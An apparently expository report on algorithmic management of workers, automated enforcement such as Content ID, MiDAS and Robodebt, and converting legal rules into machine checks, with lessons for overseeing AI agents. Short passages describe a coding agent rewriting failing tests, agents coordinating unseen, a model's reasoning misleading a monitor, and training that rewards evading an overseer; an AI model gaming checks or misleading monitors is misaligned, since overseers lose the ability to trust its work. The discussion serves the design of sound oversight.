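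Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared, so roughly 15% of all respondents lost access to their accounts despite having done nothing wrong. The true share of workers wrongly deactivated could be higher, since some innocent workers may never have obtained a review. It could also be lower among platform workers in general, if people with a grievance were more likely to respond.

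The selfie checks in India, which are meant to stop account sharing, produce both kinds of classifier error, false alarms and misses. One worker sent a photo of himself in the company T-shirt, and the platform penalised him for not wearing it. Another told Kumar and Narayanan that a friend sometimes works under his account without the check catching it.

### How workers respond

Many workers try to protect their scores. Ten of the freelancers in Bangladesh had taken low-paid work to keep their profiles active or earn ratings, and one described projects for $5 to $10. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted rides they considered unsafe because a refusal could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Accepting these rides improves the platform's figures but puts the driver in more danger.

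Others learn how the software works and use that knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that drivers who understood the assignment algorithm developed workarounds that gave them some of the control the app did not offer. Employees of conventional companies do the same. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) cites research on warehouse workers who appear to comply while playing "work games" that undermine the company's metrics.

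Drivers' best-known counter-move exploits surge pricing, which raises fares when passengers outnumber available drivers. In 2017, Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson described how drivers used online forums to arrange mass log-offs. If 30 of the 40 drivers waiting at an airport log off just before a flight lands, for example, the software registers a shortage and raises the fare, and the 30 log back on to collect it. Both researchers also worked on *What people hate about being managed by algorithms* (2019), which draws on interviews with 34 Uber drivers in New York and London and an analysis of more than 1,000 forum posts.

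Drivers who log off together to raise fares are gaming the pricing rule in the strict sense. Higher fares are supposed to draw drivers to places that lack them, but these drivers are already there. The rule works as its designers intended, and the error is to treat the number of drivers logged in as the number available. Forum posts show that drivers organised such log-offs, but not how often the log-offs raised fares.

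In Delhi, Kumar and Narayanan observed workers for a quick-delivery company log off for a different purpose. The workers switched off their accounts and stopped taking orders because the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. Some workers whose pay had not changed joined in. The company raised its payouts, and the strike ended. The strikers withdrew their labour without misleading the software, and the app made it easy to do so together.

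### What workers and companies gain

Platforms also help people who had few alternatives. One electrician whom Kumar and Narayanan interviewed had gone door to door with his business card and found no work. He now supports his family through an app and is paying off his debts. Some platforms convert speech to text for people who read poorly, and some log drivers off after a set number of hours to prevent fatigue. Many of the workers would still have preferred another job.

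Ratings can carry customers' prejudice, but they can also help workers overcome it. Hasan and Hasan cite a study of oDesk, the platform that became Upwork, which found that employers were less likely to hire applicants from poorer countries. A verified work history improved those applicants' chances more than other applicants'. This automatic record gave distant employers a reason to trust people they would otherwise have passed over.

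For companies, the main benefit is coordination. No human dispatcher could match thousands of riders with thousands of meals every few minutes. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews related evidence from software development, where people who adopted AI tools spent less time on project management and more on technical work. This evidence concerns AI assistants rather than automated managers, but it suggests that some management work is overhead that workers would gladly give up.

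Defenders of algorithmic management add that human bosses can be capricious or abusive. A dispatcher who shouts at drivers and saves the best shifts for friends is also opaque and biased, and some workers reasonably prefer an app. That comparison is fair, but workers may still want some human involvement. The Indian workers wanted to be able to phone a person about a penalty and get an answer within a fixed time.

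The design of a system matters as much as whether a company uses one. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) describes a laboratory experiment for the OECD in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a new technology. They agreed on a design that they thought would keep the company's productivity gains and improve workers' jobs. The result concerns what the participants expected, not what happened in a workplace, and Milanez calls for larger studies in more sectors and countries to confirm it.

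### What European law requires

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Alongside rules on when a platform worker counts as an employee, the directive has several requirements for algorithmic management:

- Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them and make decisions about them.
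- Workers can contest significant decisions and have a human review them.
- Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and must give workers a private channel for communicating with one another.
- Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

Only four countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline to implement the EU directive on gig work (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery, drivers*, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive (Haász, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli reported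 that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. On the day itself, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

It is therefore too early to know whether these remedies work. The older data protection law was enough to fine Uber, but that case concerned events that began eight years earlier, and a driver who loses an account needs an answer much sooner.

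Green's objection to similar policies also applies to the requirement for a human decision, because a nominal approval can satisfy the letter of the rule. Lee, Lee and Mutlu interviewed 16 people who work with AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. In the banks, software approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain decisions they had not made to customers. Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the worker remains responsible for a decision the software now makes. An employee who signs hundreds of suspensions a day on a computer's recommendation would be in a similar position. The rule protects drivers only if that employee has the time, evidence and authority to refuse.

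### Where the comparison with AI systems fails

Most objections to algorithmic management concern what it does to workers. On the ordinary view, an AI system has no livelihood or dignity to harm, so its operator may record everything it does, suspend it on slight suspicion and give it no reasons. It would be unacceptable to treat a human driver this way.

If software wrongly suspends a driver, the driver loses income, but if it wrongly stops a coding agent, the user usually loses only some time. A company can therefore accept a higher false-alarm rate for AI agents than for workers in return for a lower miss rate, at least until the interruptions annoy users so much that they turn the overseer off.

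Discipline also works differently for AI agents. A driver who needs the money has a reason to keep their rating above the deactivation threshold, but an AI agent has no income to lose, so the threat of deactivation gives it no comparable reason to behave. If an agent did act to avoid deactivation, that would itself be a safety problem. A developer can block individual actions or retrain the model instead of rewarding or replacing it.

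Retraining is far more direct than anything an employer can do to a worker, but it can go wrong much as algorithmic management does when drivers game it. If a developer rewards a model whenever the overseer finds no fault, training favours any behaviour that gets past the overseer, good or bad.

AI systems are also much easier to study than workers. Kumar and Narayanan had to rely on what people told them, and no researcher can rerun a driver's day under identical conditions. A developer can give an agent the same task a thousand times, plant violations among the cases and count how many the overseer misses. Evidence on the error rates of AI overseers should therefore be better than the poor evidence available for algorithmic management.

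Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, unlike Uber's 450,000 drivers, who had different habits. One correction can fix every copy, but until someone makes it, the flaw affects every task of that kind. The overseer may be another copy of the model it checks, with the same blind spots. Research on drivers offers little guidance on this case, because dispatch software does not drive and so cannot share a driver's bad habits.

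### Where the comparison holds

Gaming carries over to AI systems almost unchanged, because it requires only a gap between a measure and its purpose and some pressure to do well on the measure, without any resentment or fear. Drivers changed the number that the pricing software relied on. Similarly, a coding agent that has learned to make tests pass can rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the program. Several agents might also coordinate, as the drivers did, but without a forum where researchers could read about it.

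Measures can also mislead when nobody games them. Kumar and Narayanan describe drivers whose platform recorded a late start after a five-minute delay, regardless of traffic. An overseer that judges agents by the number of tasks they finish would similarly penalise an agent for stopping to ask whether the user really wanted to delete something, even though asking was the right thing to do.

Perhaps the most useful lesson concerns the loss of local knowledge. A client abroad saw only that a freelancer had gone silent, and an AI overseer may see only that an agent has issued an unusual command. The overseen system could explain itself, but explanations can mislead, as a model's written reasoning misled a monitor in Anthropic's tests. The BBC report that saved two of Meem Jahan's contracts worked better because it came from neither the client nor the freelancer. An overseer likewise needs evidence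 from a source other than the agent, such as a server's log of an outage or the user's message approving the command.

Workers have also supplied much of the information about what goes wrong. Complaints from 171 drivers led to the Uber fine, and the research on ratings and deactivation consists largely of interviews with the people affected. An AI agent doesn't file a complaint when it is wrongly blocked. Users will report some of these false alarms, but they may never learn that the overseer missed a problem. The company therefore has to look for both kinds of error itself, for example by having people re-examine a random sample of the overseer's decisions.

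Oversight of an AI system can still harm the people around it. A freelancer who relies on a coding agent may miss a deadline when an overseer stops it, and the client will again hear nothing. Transcripts of an agent's work contain the user's messages and files, so recording the agent without limits is also surveillance of the user. When an agent helps to decide who gets a loan, a shift or a welfare payment, an overseer's mistake can cost someone their income.

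For these people, the remedies in the directive still make sense. They need to know that an automated overseer exists and what it checks, to receive a reason when it stops their work, and to reach someone who can reverse the decision. Other people never chose to use the agent, such as a colleague whose files it deletes after the overseer allows the command. A right of appeal for users doesn't protect that colleague, whose safety depends on how often the overseer misses harmful commands.

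## Automated enforcement against people on platforms and by governments

Online platforms have used software to enforce rules for longer, and at a larger scale, than almost anyone else. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which searches uploaded videos for copyrighted material, and by 2025 it was making 2.5 billion claims a year. Governments have also used software to enforce rules, including eligibility rules for welfare benefits. In Michigan and Australia, software much simpler than YouTube's led to false accusations and unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people.

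### Matching known items and classifying new ones

Content moderation means deciding which posts, videos and accounts may stay on a platform. *Algorithmic content moderation* (Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, 2020) distinguishes two ways of automating it, matching and classification.

Matching compares an upload with items that people have already identified. The software turns each file into a hash, a short string of data that works like a fingerprint, and looks for it in a database. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone could escape detection by adding a border. Platforms therefore prefer perceptual hashes, which record features that people notice, such as corners in an image or frequencies in a recording, so that similar files have similar hashes. But an attacker can alter a banned image until its hash matches that of a harmless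 one, such as a company logo. If a moderator adds that hash to the database, the software will block the logo too.

The method can work very quickly. In March 2019 a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand. Over the next 24 hours, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times. Facebook's software blocked about 1.2 million of these copies at upload, but some 300,000 got through.

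Classification deals with material that nobody has seen before. People label thousands of examples, and a model learns patterns from them and scores new posts. Facebook used the scores from its terrorist content classifier to decide which posts human reviewers saw first, and removed a post automatically only if its score was very high.

Classifiers make cruder mistakes. In 2017, Google's Perspective tool rated the single word "Arabs" as 63% toxic and "I love führer" as 3% toxic. Current language models are unlikely to make these errors, but some of the context needed to judge a post is not in the post. The same footage of an atrocity could be propaganda or evidence, depending on who posted it and why. YouTube's software removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in Syria.

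Matching leads to fewer wrong removals because a person has already judged the original item. However, it applies that judgement to every copy, including one in a news report, because the software checks only whether two files are the same. The rule usually depends on how the file is being used.

### Three political problems

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach argue that automation can worsen three existing problems of moderation, even if the software is accurate.

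One problem with automated moderation is opacity. People whose posts are removed can rarely find out whether software was involved or which criteria it applied, and companies keep their databases of banned material closed even to trusted auditors. By 2020, thirteen companies shared a database of terrorist content, although each had its own definition of terrorism. Automation did not create this problem, since human moderation was secretive too. Software could even keep a better record than a human moderator, though this helps only if the company lets someone examine it.

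Automated enforcement also raises a problem of fairness. A classifier for offensive speech has to apply a definition of offence, and any definition protects some groups better than others. Facebook once wrote hate speech rules that were supposed to treat all racial categories equally but failed to protect subgroups such as black children. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would have applied the same unfair rule, only faster and in more places.

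Automation can also make political choices look technical. Facebook boasted of proactively removing 99.6% of terrorist propaganda, but it published removal figures only for al-Qaeda and ISIS. The percentage does not settle who counts as a terrorist, one of the most disputed questions in politics. Gorwa and colleagues compare this with spam filters, which work so well that hardly anyone still asks who decided what spam is. That seems harmless for unwanted advertising but would be more worrying for political speech, where people need to see a rule to argue about it.

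### How a Content ID claim works

Content ID relies on matching. A typical case goes through these steps:

1. A rightsholder, such as a record label, uploads a reference recording and chooses what should happen to matching videos. It can block them, take their advertising revenue or only track their audience.
2. YouTube compares every new upload with the reference recordings. A match creates a claim, and the rightsholder's choice takes effect automatically.
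3. The uploader can accept the claim or dispute it, for example because the video is a parody.
4. The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request the video's removal. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires.
5. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. A claimant who still insists must file a formal removal request, which can put a "strike" on the uploader's channel. If the uploader contests that as well, YouTube restores the video unless the claimant goes to court.

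A Content ID claim is a milder sanction than a strike. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim affects the video but usually not the channel. Rightsholders chose to take the revenue in over 90% of claims in 2025, so most of the videos stayed online. The 2025 counts below come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

| Stage | Result in 2025 |
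|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51%) |
| Disputes that ended in the uploader's favour | 67.42%, or about 8.7 million |
| Further appeals that uploaders won | 75% |
| Claims that only a court could settle | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | Fewer than 1% of those 10,698 |

### Why few disputes do not mean few errors

The digital rights group EFF objects to YouTube treating the low dispute rate as evidence that errors are rare. The rate counts only people who complained, so it leaves out uploaders who never noticed a wrong claim, did not know the law or had too little money at stake to bother. Creators have also told EFF that they fear losing their channel if they dispute a claim.

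The published counts are therefore compatible with very different error rates. Suppose every claim that an uploader successfully disputed was wrong. If uploaders disputed every wrong claim, about 8.7 million claims were wrong, or 0.35% of the total. If they disputed only one in thirty, about 260 million were wrong, or more than 10%.

The uploaders' high success rate does not settle the question either. People are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case, so disputed claims are not a representative sample of all claims. The claimant also makes the first decision on each dispute. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* explains that uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or fails to respond in time. The outcome therefore doesn't always show whether the claim was valid, since a claimant can miss the deadline on a valid claim or uphold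 an invalid one.

Dispute rates also depend on the stakes. Uploaders appealed 9.9% of the removals requested through YouTube's public web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the difference may come from false requests, since YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of web form requests probably asserted ownership falsely. But a removal also takes the video down and can lead to a strike, so the uploader has a stronger reason to object.

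Measuring accuracy directly requires test cases with known answers. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos privately and recorded how Content ID responded. They found that the technology was advanced and looked for the source of its problems in the institutional arrangements around it. This makes sense because a fingerprint can show which recording is in a video, but not who owns the recording or whether the law allows the use.

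YouTube limits the damage from false ownership claims by restricting access to Content ID, which only 7,626 rightsholders had in 2025. Other tools are open to many more people. In October 2026, Media Nov Records used one of them, an automated takedown tool, against Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. The company runs 500 channels, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026).

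Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that YouTube's automated system removed the musician's video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company that made the claim dropped it within minutes of an email from a reporter at the news site 404 Media. A person who looked up the song could have found the error just as quickly.

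### Automated decisions and appeals under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a statement of their reasons for each moderation decision to a public database. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained about 3.8 billion statements from the previous 180 days. Platforms had labelled 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

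This percentage depends on how the platforms label their own decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reporting of eight large social media platforms and found problems at all of them. It cites earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports, but did not label the corresponding decisions in the database as fully automated. The database also omits the posts, so outsiders cannot check whether the decisions were right.

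Appeals provide some evidence of errors. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. As with Content ID, these percentages cover only decisions that people chose to contest, so they can't be generalized to all decisions.

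The Act lets a platform use software alone for the first decision, but not for an appeal. Qualified staff must supervise appeals, and the platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). This division is practical because it directs scarce human attention to cases where somebody has objected.

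The rule has two weaknesses. A reviewer who approves the software's decision without examining it may satisfy the rule on paper, which is Green's objection to human oversight in general. The reviewer also needs evidence, which may not be available. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, reports that between April 2025 and March 2026, when users contested an account suspension, platforms were in most cases "unable or unwilling" to provide the content behind it. Without that content, nobody outside the platform can judge whether the suspension was justified.

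### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. Among other tasks, it looked for people who had claimed unemployment benefits while hiding their wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but entitlement to benefits depended on weekly earnings, so MiDAS spread the quarterly total evenly over the weeks.

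Suppose a worker earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits for the remaining seven. Averaging the earnings over the quarter gives $600 for every week, so the worker appears to have hidden $4,200 while on benefits.

After inferring from an average that a person had hidden earnings, MiDAS also had to establish that they had lied deliberately. It sent them a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, asking whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, the software could automatically find them guilty of fraud.

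People had to repay the benefits with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds. Some learned of the accusation only when the state took the money, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of these. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and the agency reversed 44% of those. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference does not show exactly how much the staff helped. But the 44% reversal rate shows that staff involvement was not enough to prevent frequent errors.

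Several people could have caught the error. An employer could have told the agency which weeks the person had worked, and agency staff could have asked. A judge hearing an appeal could see that one accusation was false, but could not see the thousands like it. Inside the agency, a high number of fraud findings looked like success, and the penalties brought in money.

Lawyers who represented many claimants could more easily notice the pattern. In April 2015, a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers sued, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings later that year. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

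### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government made the same kind of inference on a larger scale. Its welfare agency, Centrelink, calculated benefits from a person's income in each fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. A scheme that began in 2015, commonly known as Robodebt, compared the two. When they did not agree, the person had to explain the difference, if necessary with payslips that could be several years old. If the person could not, the system divided the annual income by 26 and calculated a debt from that fortnightly average.

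Averaging gives the right answer only for someone with a steady income. A student might earn A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then have no income and claim benefits for the other six. Averaged over the year, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student seems to owe money despite having reported everything correctly.

Before the scheme, Centrelink officers examined about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask an employer for the missing details. At its peak, the automated system sent that many letters in a week. It did this largely by skipping the investigation, and recipients had to prove they owed nothing.

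The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that many people had had the chance to stop it:

- Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers considered did not mention the problem.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, investigated in 2017 and recommended improvements, but did not find the scheme unlawful. The Royal Commission concluded that the departments had misled the Ombudsman.
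- Also in 2017, a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The department did not appeal against them, which would have led to a public ruling, and went on using averages against everyone else.

The scheme lasted until November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2021 the same court approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

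These figures count all unlawful debts, including any owed by people who really had been overpaid. Some recipients may have been, but an average could not show it. Refunds came too late to undo all the harm. The Royal Commission heard evidence of suicides among people who had received debt notices.

### What separates tolerable cases from disastrous ones

In all three systems, software established one fact and the operator treated it as proof of another.

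| | Content ID | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software could establish | The video contains a certain recording | The person earned wages during the quarter | The person had a certain income over the year |
| What the rule required | The claimant owns the recording, and the law does not allow the use | The person deliberately hid wages while claiming benefits | The person earned too much in particular fortnights |
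| Usual sanction | Loss of advertising revenue | Repayment with a large penalty | A debt, sometimes taken from tax refunds |
| First decision on an objection | The claimant | The agency | The department |
| Who revealed the scale of the errors | Nobody for the system as a whole, though researchers have tested it | The agency, after a lawsuit | The courts, after about four years |

A rule suits automatic enforcement when the software can check the fact the rule depends on. Content ID comes closest to meeting this condition, because the match is usually right and most disagreements concern ownership or permitted use. The benefit systems had the wrong data from the start, and better software could not have recovered weekly wages from a quarterly total. The missing facts were in payslips and employers' records, but obtaining them would have taken the agencies time.

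Errors do less harm when a sanction can be reversed. An uploader who loses a month of advertising revenue can usually recover, and the platform can repay the money. A family whose wages the state has seized may miss the rent and lose its home, and a refund four years later does not undo that. The same problem arises when software closes drivers' accounts. An authority can delay a sanction that is hard to reverse until the appeal is over, but Michigan and Australia often collected the money first.

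An appeal works only if people learn of the decision, have the means to contest it and reach someone with the evidence and authority to change it. Carney's rulings show that an appeal must also be able to change the rule behind the decision. He ruled correctly in 2017, but each ruling cancelled one debt, and the system kept producing new ones. If the agency had been required to suspend an automated rule after losing several similar appeals, Robodebt could have ended two years earlier.

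Even a good appeals process misses people who do not complain, so someone also has to check a random sample of decisions. An investigator could have checked 20 of MiDAS's purely automatic findings with a few phone calls to employers. Because 85% of those findings were wrong, a random sample of that size would have contained about 17 errors. The people who check the sample should not depend on the system's success. Michigan's agency collected penalties from its mistaken findings, and Australian ministers had promised savings from the debts.

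It is often hard to tell from a transcript whether a user would have approved of an AI agent's command, just as it is hard to work out weekly wages from a quarterly total. Since a blocked agent does not complain when the overseer is wrong, the operator needs to set up random sampling of the overseer's decisions before the overseer starts work.

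## Turning rules into checks that a machine can run

Before one AI system can check whether another follows a rule, someone has to turn the rule into questions that the checking system can answer with the information it has. Robodebt failed at this step because its program tested average income over a year, when the rule concerned income in particular fortnights.

### Precise rules and open standards

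A program can apply a precise rule such as "Do not exceed 50 km/h" to a speed reading. But whether a driver meets an open standard such as "Drive with reasonable care" depends on the rain, the children near the road and what a careful person would have done.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems, contains both rules that a machine can check and rules that require judgment. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which software can count. It also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to have competent, adequately trained people oversee them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that the right level of competence depends on what the system does.

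Standards are especially hard to apply to AI. Judges decide whether a person took reasonable care by imagining themselves in that person's position, which they cannot do for a machine. Reed and colleagues suggest that, for now, an AI system should have to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. People who do the same work could then give evidence, as doctors do about other doctors. This process is workable in court but too slow for checking thousands of actions an hour.

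A language model can apply a standard to a written account of events, which the software behind Robodebt could not do. This greatly increases the number of rules a machine can check. But the model's answer is a judgement, and its error rates are meaningful only when measured against legally acceptable judgements. Where experts disagree, there may be no agreed answer to compare the model's with.

The simpler method is to replace the standard with something measurable. A company might turn "adequately trained" into "has completed the two-hour course", which a program can check against attendance records. This check would pass an employee who understood nothing and fail an experienced specialist who missed the course. If the company is judged only on completion, it also has a reason to make the course shorter and easier.

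Reed and colleagues see this problem in the AI Act. Its detailed process requirements tend to make compliance a "tick-box activity", because a regulator can verify that a company tested its system and completed the documents, but need not judge whether it did either well. Whether the requirements improve safety depends on how well the drafters predicted what would be needed, and a requirement that suits credit scoring may be useless for content moderation.

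With stand-ins, companies know in advance what they must do, and an outsider can repeat the test and get the same answer. Stand-ins work best for deciding what to investigate. A missing certificate is a good reason to ask about someone's training, but having one does not show that the person is competent.

### A worked example: serious incidents

The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm. The table breaks this definition into conditions and shows what checking each one would require.

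| Condition | A program could test | A language model could judge | Facts needed from outside the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system malfunctioned or was involved in an incident | Crashes, error codes and missing outputs | Whether an output was unreasonable given the input | Whether staff entered the right information |
| Harm 1: a person died or suffered serious harm to health | Little, unless it has access to medical records | Whether a described injury is serious | Hospital and death records |
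| Harm 2: critical infrastructure suffered serious and irreversible disruption | How long the AI system was down | Whether the described disruption is serious | The operator's account of the damage and whether anyone can undo it |
| Harm 3: someone breached EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | Different results for different recorded groups | Whether the facts resemble known cases of discrimination | Characteristics the system does not record, and in disputed cases a court ruling |
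| Harm 4: property or the environment suffered serious harm | Sensor readings above a limit | Whether the described harm is serious | Repair costs or soil and water samples |
| The incident led to the harm, directly or indirectly | Whether the incident came first | Whether a causal explanation is plausible | What would have happened otherwise |

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency. It ranks a man with chest pain as non-urgent, and he dies after waiting three hours. A program that checks whether the system ran normally and produced a valid ranking would find nothing wrong. A language model that reads the patient's notes could flag the ranking as strange, but it would have no information about his death unless the hospital shared its records. Establishing whether earlier treatment would have saved him requires a medical investigation.

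Most of the difficulty is in obtaining the answers. Combining them is easy, since a serious incident requires the first condition, the last one and at least one of the four harms.

A stand-in such as "any outage longer than 30 minutes" would miss the man's death and report a harmless outage at night. The supplier would do better to have the language model flag even mildly suspicious cases, then have someone ask the hospital what happened to those patients. Many of these calls would turn out to be unnecessary, but that is much less serious than leaving a death unreported. The supplier would also need reports of deaths that the model had not flagged, or nobody would discover what it had missed.

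### Automated compliance and the costs that remain

Finding and reporting incidents is one of many compliance tasks that AI could take over. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) predict in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that AI agents will do much of this work cheaply and with little supervision. The two lawyers generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that automation would make the choice less painful. Compliance can be expensive. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion, and one study found that the average US firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on regulatory tasks.

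The technical tasks they list include:

- attacking a model to find its weaknesses, known as red-teaming;
- running safety tests;
- protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft;
- using AI feedback to train models to behave as intended;
- explaining how a model reaches its decisions.

The administrative tasks include following changes in the law, turning them into company procedures, filing reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators.

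Automation would not remove every burden of regulation. An AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre, and some red-teaming requires people by definition. If a law makes a developer wait six months before releasing a model's weights, automation cannot shorten the wait. Regulation can also keep useful products off the market. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study that found the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google Play to leave.

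In *Toward Compliance Zero*, the law professor Paul Ohm (2025) goes further, arguing that the cost of compliance will fall so close to zero that we should treat most regulations as imposing no compliance burden. He reasons that most compliance work is a simpler kind of legal work, and that language models already summarise laws, analyse data and write reports. After going through the AI Act, he concludes that AI can automate every supposedly burdensome obligation "partially or entirely".

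The disagreement is partly about definitions. Ohm counts the effort of complying, such as paperwork and risk assessment, but not the changes in behaviour or design that a law demands. If a law banned facial recognition, he would not count what the police spend on replacing it. O'Keefe and Frazier also count the cost of redesigning a product. They expect more of the work to be hard to automate than Ohm does. They also note that even if he is right about the future, legislators must decide what to do before costs have fallen.

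Ohm accepts some exceptions. Rules that require a board to deliberate or a company to consult the public need people, ambiguous rules are hard to automate, and running the AI costs money. Some sceptics think AI is too unreliable for compliance work. Ohm replies that such unreliable technology would itself need strict regulation. This is a fair argument for regulating AI, but it does not show that compliance would be cheap.

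"Partially" also covers a wide range of cases. AI can describe a training dataset in seconds if someone has recorded where the data came from. If nobody has, the company must trace the sources, and a well-written description would only hide the fact that they are unknown. Establishing the facts may well remain a lot of work even when writing the documents takes almost none.

### Laws that wait for the technology

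If AI will make a rule cheaper to follow, a legislature could pass the rule now and delay its effect until that happens. O'Keefe and Frazier call this an "automatability trigger". They illustrate it with a bill that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain models without authorisation. The bill covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing power to train and that make it substantially easier or cheaper for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen.

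Human experts now do much of the work of assessing this ability, which a small company may be unable to afford. The bill would therefore take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated tool existed that:

- could tell whether the law covers a model, with a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of at most 1% each;
- was available to every regulated firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
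- produced a summary that people could easily review.

The numbers are only illustrations. The design is attractive because it limits costs for every regulated firm, whereas most current proposals try to apply only to firms rich enough to bear them. The trigger would also give anyone who builds the tool a market for it. The main danger, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that models may learn to help with pathogens before any tool can detect it, leaving the law without effect when people need it.

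The 1% condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Even a tool that made no mistakes would have to identify about 300 models known to be dangerous before testers could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 1%. There may never be 300 such models, and building them for testing would be reckless. The Secretary would have to accept weaker evidence or wait indefinitely. The companies best able to build the tool may also be the ones the law would regulate, so they would have little reason to hurry. A fixed latest start date would limit the delay, but some firms would face higher costs if the tool was not ready by then.

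### Algorithms that check and repair

The proposals so far use AI to help a company follow rules at particular moments, such as before a release. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, want algorithms to keep an AI system compliant throughout its life. They argue that modern systems change so often that a manual assessment may be out of date as soon as it is finished.

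Their design has two parts, an Inspector and a Mechanic. The Inspector compares information about the system with the law. If it finds a violation, it sends a diagnosis to the Mechanic, which edits the system's code, data, model or documents. The Inspector then checks again, and the process repeats until the Inspector finds no violation. For instance, the AI Act requires training data to be reasonably free of errors. If a dataset breached this requirement, the Inspector would have to identify both the dataset and the provision, so that the Mechanic could correct the errors without repeating the assessment.

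This is a research plan with suggestions for measuring progress, not a working product. Marino and Lane require the Inspector's information to be complete, up to date and verifiable. If a relevant fact is missing, the Inspector may pass a system that breaks the law. Verification is the hardest requirement because data and models often come from outside suppliers. Marino and Lane note that verifying a supplier's statement without direct access to the data is still an open problem.

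The loop can also pass a system that still has a violation, because it stops as soon as the Inspector finds none. Suppose the Mechanic cannot repair a certain violation, and the Inspector has an independent 10% chance of missing it on each attempt. The system then has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts. The Mechanic can also edit documents, so when a system does not match its description, the easiest repair may be to change the description. An independent check on a sample of the systems that passed would show how often this happens.

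### Meta's automated risk reviews

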